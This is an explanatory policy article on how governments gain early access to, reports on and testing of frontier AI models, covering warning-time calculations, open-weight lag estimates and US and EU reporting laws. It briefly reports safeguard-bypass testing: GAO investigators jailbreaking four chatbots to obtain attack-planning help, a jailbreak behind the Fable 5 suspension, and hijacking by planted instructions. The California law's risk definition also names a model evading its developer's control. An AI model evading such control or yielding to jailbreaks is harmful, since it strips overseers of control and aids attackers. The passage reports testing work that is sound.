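# Government Visibility into Frontier AI Models: Early Access, Testing and the Limits of Verification

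## What governments want to see of a new AI model, and at what stage

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability any developer has reached. A handful of companies build these models, and for a time before each release only they know what the newest one can do. Governments want to find out sooner, because some of these abilities could cause large-scale harm. For example, a model that helps the people who maintain a bank's software find security flaws can also help a thief find them. Writers on AI policy use "visibility" to mean what a government knows, and can check, about models, their abilities and their use.

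### Basic terms

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A foundation model learns from broad text, code or image data and can be used for many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply before anybody has shown that a particular model is dangerous, so the definition requires only that a model could be dangerous, and it covers models more capable than the best existing ones. Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, is a frontier model. The definition leaves out narrow systems, even harmful ones. For example, researchers once set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That program is not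 a frontier model, and Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted law would suit it better.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as enabling a person without scientific training to design and make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that nobody has settled where "sufficiently dangerous" begins. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give the model software whose security flaws the tester already knows, and count how many the model finds.

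Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a method of getting around them. Anthropic's June release is an unusually clear example of safeguards because the company offered one underlying model in two forms. The Estonian technology site am.ee reported in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) that Fable 5 diverts or blocks sensitive requests about computer security, biology and chemistry, while Mythos 5 lacks those restrictions and is available only to vetted government cyber defenders and research partners. Any dangerous ability in the underlying model is present in both forms.

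Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, run them and alter them. Users can therefore remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasted Meta and EleutherAI, which published weights, with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers at the time could only send requests to the companies' servers.

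### One model from training to imitation

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a convenient case to follow, since the US government met the model at several points of its life.

**Training.** Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that a developer has to plan and budget for computing power before training a model, and that the amount gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. During training, the developer's staff can test unfinished versions. Outsiders know only what the company tells them, and companies now disclose less than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's computing power and design, citing competition and safety. In the worst case that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes, a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists.

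**Use by the developer's staff.** After training, and often well before release, employees work with the model and paid testers try it out. Anderljung and colleagues noted that this blurs the line between development and deployment, and that a company may never intend to release some models. This stage can last a long time. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, but the model's documentation suggests that the company had developed it a year earlier. Employees learn what such a model is good for by using it every day, while a government has to rely on reports or an invitation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before launch the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and its own teams, who together spent thousands of hours attacking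 the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, no tester found a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of cyber abilities at once.

**Access for trusted partners.** Selected organisations then receive the model before the public, mainly so they can repair their own defences, and people outside the company learn what it can do. Mythos 5 never went further than this stage. The US government has since become involved in choosing the partners, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of its trusted-partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. DW reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

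**Public release.** Fable 5 reached ordinary customers on 9 June 2026. Once a model is public, users find things that its developers missed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said years earlier that some of a model's abilities come to light only after a million people have it. New techniques can also make a model more capable. People discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improves its answers, and a model with a search engine or a calculator can do more than the same model without one. An evaluation before release may therefore miss abilities that emerge later.

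Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and the company switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Officials lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. Fable 5 went back on general release, but Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations with federal approval, according to Newsday.

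Once a model is public, a government can also test it as an ordinary customer. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, as MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The auditors agreed that they had run too few trials to rank the products. This kind of testing also comes late by design, because it uses systems the public already has, and the findings in this case came out only in November.

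**Imitation by others.** Rivals build models that match the original, or somebody leaks or steals it. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues estimated that others usually reproduce an announced model within one to two years, though the gap varies widely. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. DeepMind announced Gopher, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on many benchmarks, 19 months after GPT-3 was announced, but the documentation suggests that DeepMind had built it within seven. An official who relied on public news would have overestimated OpenAI's lead by a year. Once others have copies, the first developer can no longer tell a government who is using the capability or for what, so asking that developer yields much less information.

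### Reports, access and inspection

A government can learn about a new AI model through reports, access and inspection, each of which provides something the others do not. If an official wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can report what its own tests found, give government scientists access to the model so they can try it themselves, or let them inspect its files to see which tests its staff ran, what the results were and whether the report summarised them fairly.

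Reports can cover the widest range of information. Kolt and colleagues list plans for coming training runs, safety-test results, accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and the measures a company takes against misuse and theft. They propose giving commercially sensitive details of development only to government, and sharing information on risks and remedies with independent experts and with developers who also submit reports. But a report contains only what the developer measured and wrote down. Mulani and Whittlestone warn that a company may also avoid running a test if it would have to hand over a bad result. They suggest assurances about how officials may use the information, and possibly some protection from liability.

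Access lets the government test a model itself, though how much it learns depends on the version it gets. Testing Fable 5 shows whether the safeguards hold, while Mythos 5 reveals more of the capabilities they restrict. Mulani and Whittlestone insisted that access does not replace reports, and wanted one report at least a month before training and a fuller one at least a month before deployment. A report can arrive before training starts, whereas access requires a finished model. It can also include results from tests that the government lacks the staff or skill to run, and facts that using a model does not reveal, such as the chips used to train it.

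Inspection is routine in other fields, such as research on dangerous pathogens. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how US laboratories that handle certain pathogens must register with the government, after which inspectors confirm what the laboratories have disclosed. Aviation authorities may also examine new aircraft technology. In AI, the recent American examples involve private firms. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give access to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, they receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. This access goes much deeper than trying out a finished model, but the evaluators are under contract to OpenAI, and a government sees what they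 report. The same is true of the external auditors that six companies agreed to hire by the end of 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Looking without the power to forbid

None of these measures gives a government a say over whether a model is released, which would require a licensing power. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission to deploy a model widely, or even to train it, much as a drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing both deployment and training, and would reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate. McKernon and colleagues deliberately left licensing out of their proposal. A developer would have to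 enter a model in a national register before deployment and would be fined for failing to, but once the model was registered, the developer could deploy it without waiting for approval.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary scheme in which the US government can examine the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

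The separation makes sense because companies will show more to an office that cannot punish them for it, and because a government that does not yet understand a technology is likely to write poor conditions into a licence. The drawback is that an official who finds something alarming may have no means of acting on it except persuasion. Anderljung and colleagues also stressed that a regulator can enforce nothing without adequate information, so they would let it demand documents, order audits and visit sites.

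The Fable 5 affair shows that the line is less clear in practice. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license, the administration took a frontier model off the market. It used export-control law, which is separate from the testing scheme, and the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the step unprecedented. A company deciding whether to show officials a model must now consider government powers outside the agreement it signs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress examine how such measures affect industry's compliance.

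### From monitoring to early access, 2021–2026

The proposal was more modest at first. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments routinely measured inflation and road traffic but had no comparable figures for AI, so developments such as facial recognition and deepfakes kept surprising them. They wanted public bodies to test deployed systems continuously and to track research, partly as an early warning. They did not want early access, and they wrote in a footnote that governments should see no more of a company's information than an ordinary customer could. Without such a programme, they predicted, the gap between what companies and governments knew would grow, and unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking.

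By 2023 it no longer seemed enough for governments to see only what a customer sees. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, listed four ways for governments to gain visibility: voluntary disclosure by companies, mandatory reports, audits by the regulator or a third party, and legal protection for whistleblowers. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* that June, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Mulani and Whittlestone remarked the same week that nobody had yet worked out how the pledge would operate.

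In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. According to Kolt and colleagues, the order initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Under separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's model testers, was to receive major new models before and after release.

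Scientific American described the administration's June 2026 order as a fundamental shift from its earlier hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service also sees a shift in emphasis, from the safety of the models' own behaviour towards security against cyberattack and other outside threats. Intelligence agencies now have a leading role. In August, the National Security Agency said it wanted access to every model, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, but its deputy director did not say which companies had joined the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service lists possible gaps in the scheme: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

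## The case for early access: warning time before a capability spreads

Early access is worth having if it gives a government time to act before people outside the developer's control have the same capability. Suppose a company finds in March that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help, and criminals get hold of an equally good model in August. A health ministry that hears of the ability in March has five months to repair its systems, while one that hears of it in July has a month. That interval is the warning time, and the argument that officials should see models before the public does rests on five claims:

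1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the most capable models.
2. Nobody can reliably predict these capabilities from outside the company.
3. Other developers reproduce them within months.
4. Governments have knowledge and powers that developers lack.
5. Developers will not disclose enough unless somebody asks.

### The most capable models come first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained the order in which developers reach a capability with a small mathematical model. A developer spends i dollars on computation for training. The hardware of the day turns the dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and the algorithms of the day turn the operations into performance:

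p = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper and more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders get more performance from their budgets, so they keep reaching new levels first and smaller developers reach those levels later. If a dangerous capability requires very high performance, one of the biggest spenders will probably reach it first.

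How long followers take to catch up depends on how much less computation they use and how quickly the computation needed for a given level of capability falls. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computation would catch up in between seven months and about two years. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 even faster. It came out less than six months later and, on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, used about an eleventh of the computation. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and Kimi K2.5 a score of 148. The computation estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but a gap that closes this fast suggests that followers also learn from what the leaders have done.

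Pilz and colleagues' assumption that computation largely determines what a model can do is only roughly true. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the Chinese company Z.ai built its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the same base model as the earlier GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributed the newer model's skill in cybersecurity to further training on longer and more varied tasks. A smaller company might therefore reach one dangerous ability first by training hard for it, without having the best model overall.

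So far this does not seem to have happened in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers work that began in 2023. Throughout that time the strongest models in its tests were closed, meaning customers could use them only through the developer's own servers. A government can therefore learn about most new cyber capabilities by approaching a handful of companies.

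### Predicting a capability from outside

A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as its developer adds computation and data, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues gave examples from several language models, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They acknowledged that other researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. Even if the sceptics are right, outsiders have a practical problem because a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can test. Forecasters have also predicted progress poorly on well-known tests. For example, scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, rose faster than they expected.

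Cybersecurity provided a newer example in April 2026. After about three years of testing models, UK AISI counted the advances in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen. In July it declined to predict whether open-weight models would match them after the same delay as before.

This is a good reason for somebody to test each new model thoroughly, but the developer could do that as well as a government could. Either would still miss things. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

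### How quickly others catch up

The claim that capabilities spread within months is the best supported, because testers can give the same tasks to an open-weight model and to older closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

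UK AISI tested only cybersecurity, giving each model 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest required specialists with more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

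UK AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. This result and the earlier one give the institute's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and the simulated networks had no defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

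American officials have published their own estimates. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another Chinese company. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier across five fields (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that later Chinese model with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gave the most recent figure in October, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

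| Who measured | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | about 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
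| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates range from three to eight months and do not clearly show whether the gap is closing. UK AISI found that it narrowed, while Epoch AI's overall figure rose from three months to four. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag on public tests could be seven or eight months.

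One way for followers to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In 2023 Stanford researchers used samples from an OpenAI model to adapt Meta's LLaMA, producing an approximate copy of ChatGPT for less than $600 about three months after the original. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not answer Axios' questions.

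The copies can also be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

Rival closed developers may need only weeks to match a new capability. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and did somewhat better than it on security puzzles in CAISI's tests, but considerably worse at turning known flaws into working attacks. However, OpenAI can monitor its customers and ban them, which nobody can do for an open-weight model. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore the better guide to when criminals will have a capability without restrictions.

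### What governments can add

A company's biologists can establish that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, but they are unlikely to know that an intelligence agency is watching a group that has the pathogen and needs that advice. Governments also run hospitals, tax systems and military networks, and can order their own staff to repair them. Kolt and colleagues argued on similar grounds that government is best placed to deal with some risks. When a company reports a new cyber or biological capability, national-security specialists could propose further tests or restrictions that the company would not have thought of.

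The argument for giving governments early reports rests on principle, without data showing that governments handle them well. It also requires that the office receiving the reports keep secrets, understand the technology, have the staff and legal authority to respond, and act impartially. Governments would need time and skilled people to build such an office. An office with poor security could make matters worse by giving thieves another place to steal the test results from.

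How much a government adds depends on the danger, and it can add more against biological threats than against cyberattacks. Private companies and volunteers maintain most of the world's important software, and a developer can warn them directly. Pilz and colleagues hoped that the leading companies could use their best models to build defences before weaker models caught up, but warned that attackers may have such an advantage in biotechnology that even a superior model would not help. Vaccination campaigns and controls on dangerous materials would then matter more, and governments are mostly responsible for those.

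### What developers disclose unasked

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding results and claimed the model was the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests. CAISI noted that the company gave no results for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails or documents a model reads. CAISI then found that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. Two months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with several cyber results, including one that put it slightly ahead of Mythos 5. The company could evidently run such tests, and it published the results when they helped sell the product.

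Kolt and colleagues wrote that regulators often learn of developments late. They pointed out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not cover foundation models. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough.

A developer that would hide a dangerous capability has little reason to join a voluntary scheme and give government testers access to its model, and one that does join may well have disclosed the capability anyway. A voluntary scheme can still help when a company is willing to cooperate but has not looked hard enough for dangerous capabilities or does not know whom to tell. For unwilling companies, the claim that developers disclose too little is a better argument for a legal duty to report than for a voluntary scheme.

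### Calculating the warning time

A simple formula shows how much early access contributes:

**W = L + h − e**

Here W is the warning time in months, L is the lag between a model's release and others having the capability, h is the head start, or how long before release the government receives the model, and e is the time the government needs to test it.

With UK AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, a head start (h) of one month and one month of testing, the warning time ranges from 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 months to 7 + 1 − 1 = 7 months. Without early access, testing begins on release day, so h is zero and the government has 3 to 6 months. Early access therefore adds one month, which equals h. The rest of the warning time comes from the time imitators need and does not depend on an access agreement.

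| Situation | L | h | e | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests the model after release | 4 to 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 to 6 |
| Government receives the model a month early | 4 to 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 to 7 |
| Developer reports the capability on release day | 4 to 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 to 7 |
| Developer publishes the weights, after a month of early access | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but testing takes a week | 0 | 1 | ¼ | ¾ |
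| A thief copies the model a month before release | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If a government gets a model a month before release and takes a month to test it, the results arrive on release day and give no more warning than an honest announcement from the developer that day. Early access therefore adds most when the developer has missed a capability or says nothing about it.

Early access also matters more when the developer publishes the weights, because the capability spreads at release. L is then zero, and the head start is the only warning a government can get. Yet The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House's voluntary review did not yet appear to cover open-source models. A jailbreak has a similar effect on a closed model, since anyone who finds one on release day has the capability that day.

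Theft can remove the warning. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but according to *The Closing Window* a few are enough to run it, and the weights of the largest open-weight models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a thief takes the model on release day, L is zero. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a thief can also take it before release, which makes L negative. In the last row of the table, the thief has the capability a month before the government knows it exists. Testing the model will not reveal the theft, so a government that relies on early access also has to care about the developer's security.

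Under this formula, postponing a release lengthens the head start but does not always add warning time. If officials hold a model back for an extra month, a rival building its own version independently still finishes on the same date. The head start grows by a month, the lag shrinks by a month, and the warning time is unchanged. Postponement gains time only against imitators who need the released model, for instance to distil it. To gain time against independent rivals, the government has to see the model earlier in its development.

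The warning time W is long enough only if it exceeds D, the time defenders need. In cybersecurity, D includes the time to find a flaw, write a fix and install it on users' machines. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because a published fix can reveal a flaw to attackers before users are protected, defenders have to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and installing it.

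### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5. The company described it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. It did not put the model on general sale but gave it to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counted 12 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and 40 other organisations. Anthropic said at the time that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, many of them more than ten years old.

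UK AISI's testing confirms that the advance was unusually large. Supporters of mandatory early access can point out that Anthropic alone decided whether to tell anyone and which 52 organisations would get a chance to repair their software first. A less careful company with the same model could have sold it to everybody that day. Two months later, the US government created its early-access scheme by executive order.

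Opponents can cite the same events, because Anthropic disclosed the capability and restricted access to it before any such scheme existed. It also went directly to the organisations that could repair the software. By the company's count, defenders soon found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, although flaws still have to be repaired after they are found.

It is harder to say whether the model caught officials unprepared, because a large jump in test results does not rule out earlier warnings. The episode is better evidence of the value of disclosure by a willing company, which can be considerable, than of what an unwilling company would have done.

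The warning may also have been shorter than Anthropic expected. According to Exame, the company thought other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported after five months that such models had arrived, naming Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and officials distrust open-weight models.

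The other figures partly support them. Z.ai reported a score of 54 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. CAISI had measured 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, but under its own test conditions, and nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figure when the company announced it. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months suggests a wider gap. If GLM-5.3 came out in late August, as Z.ai had planned, its overall cyber ability would have matched that of closed models from about February, before Mythos Preview. An open-weight model may have come close to Mythos Preview at the skill that caused the alarm while remaining behind it overall.

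### Objections

Some critics say governments should test what everyone else can use. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, downloading the weights from a public website and running the model on its own servers without needing the developer's permission. Its assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, and by then anyone could have had the model for three weeks. In its capability tests, CAISI also used versions of the closed models Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers do not get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off.

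Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can train for them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that CAISI wrote itself. Public tests are still good enough to follow the general trend, as *How far behind are open models* also found, so a government that only wants to know the trend does not need early access.

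A warning may also go unused. UK AISI can tell British organisations that they have a few months to prepare, and the National Cyber Security Centre can advise them to improve their basic security, but a hospital with old computers and no spare money may do nothing. The Next Web pointed out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Glasswing avoided some of this difficulty by giving the people who maintained the software both the warning and a tool for finding the flaws. A government will gain little from getting test results a month early if it keeps them classified. It needs to decide beforehand who will receive a warning and what they are supposed to do. Anderljung and colleagues cited the precedent of security researchers, who commonly keep a flaw quiet until the affected company has had time to fix it.

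Governments might do more good by spending the money on general defences. Faster updates, reliable backups and better disease surveillance help against every model, including foreign and stolen ones that no government sees in advance. Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, makes a related case for openness. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and he told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools, not just the partners a few closed companies select.

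This is a strong argument for paying for general defences first. But a defender with limited money also has to know which weaknesses to repair, and the newest model can help find them while attackers still have only older models. Spending on early access and spending on general defences therefore support each other, at least in cybersecurity. Where a new capability strongly favours attackers, Pilz and colleagues wanted governments to spot it early and prepare ways to restrict its spread, which general defences would not let them do.

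Companies worry most about losing ground to foreign rivals. If an American developer leads by four to seven months, a review that delays its release by one month uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. A Chinese competitor outside the scheme faces no such delay and may gain customers. The government can get its head start without delaying the release if it tests while the developer is still doing its own checks, as American and British officials did with Fable 5. This requires the government to have enough trained staff and computing power to finish on time, and the developer to be willing to hand over a nearly finished model.

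## Reports that developers must file on models and incidents

A company that stays out of a voluntary testing scheme may still have a legal duty to report. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of very large models to describe those models and disclose certain accidents. An office that can understand these reports costs less than a laboratory that can test models.

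### From trigger to recipient

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the three American state laws, and the other two states copied much of its wording. Some of its duties apply when a developer releases a model, and others apply when an accident happens.

SB 53 requires a company releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report on its website by release day, covering the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. If the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before, it counts as a "large frontier developer", and the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury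 of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The state sees the report no earlier than the public does, but the report saves it the time that testing would take.

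Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they decide when a model's abilities have become dangerous, what they do in response, and how they protect unreleased weights. Developers write these promises themselves, but the state's Attorney General can sue those that break them. Large developers also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

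Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The office must review each report from a developer. It may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 it will produce a yearly summary without names. The law gives the office no power to question the developer, inspect its files or hold back a release.

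The act's penalty clause allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. A young company with a very large model and little revenue must also report its incidents, yet the clause sets no fine if it fails to do so.

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen noted that the new act dropped SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its annual outside audits. Other states have since adopted these requirements. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the 72-hour deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has the same deadline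 and also requires annual outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three acts amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states.

The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model passes the Act's computation threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. Since companies plan their computation in advance, the notice can arrive before training has finished. None of the American acts requires a notice just because a company is training a large model. President Biden's 2023 executive order did, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

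New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
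| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Report on a model | To the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing the model will | Public, by release day | Public, by release day | Public, by release day |
| Report on an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
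| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

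The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large.

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence in logs on a Monday that a model has caused an injury, and an internal investigation confirms it three weeks later. In New York or Illinois, the report is due that Thursday, because the logs already support a reasonable belief that the incident occurred. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, and file 36 days after the engineer found the logs.

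### Counting the computation

All four laws pick out models by the number of operations in their training, which a developer can estimate before it starts. For most language models the estimate needs only two figures:

**C = 6ND**

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on. The formula multiplies by 6 because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

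Take a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

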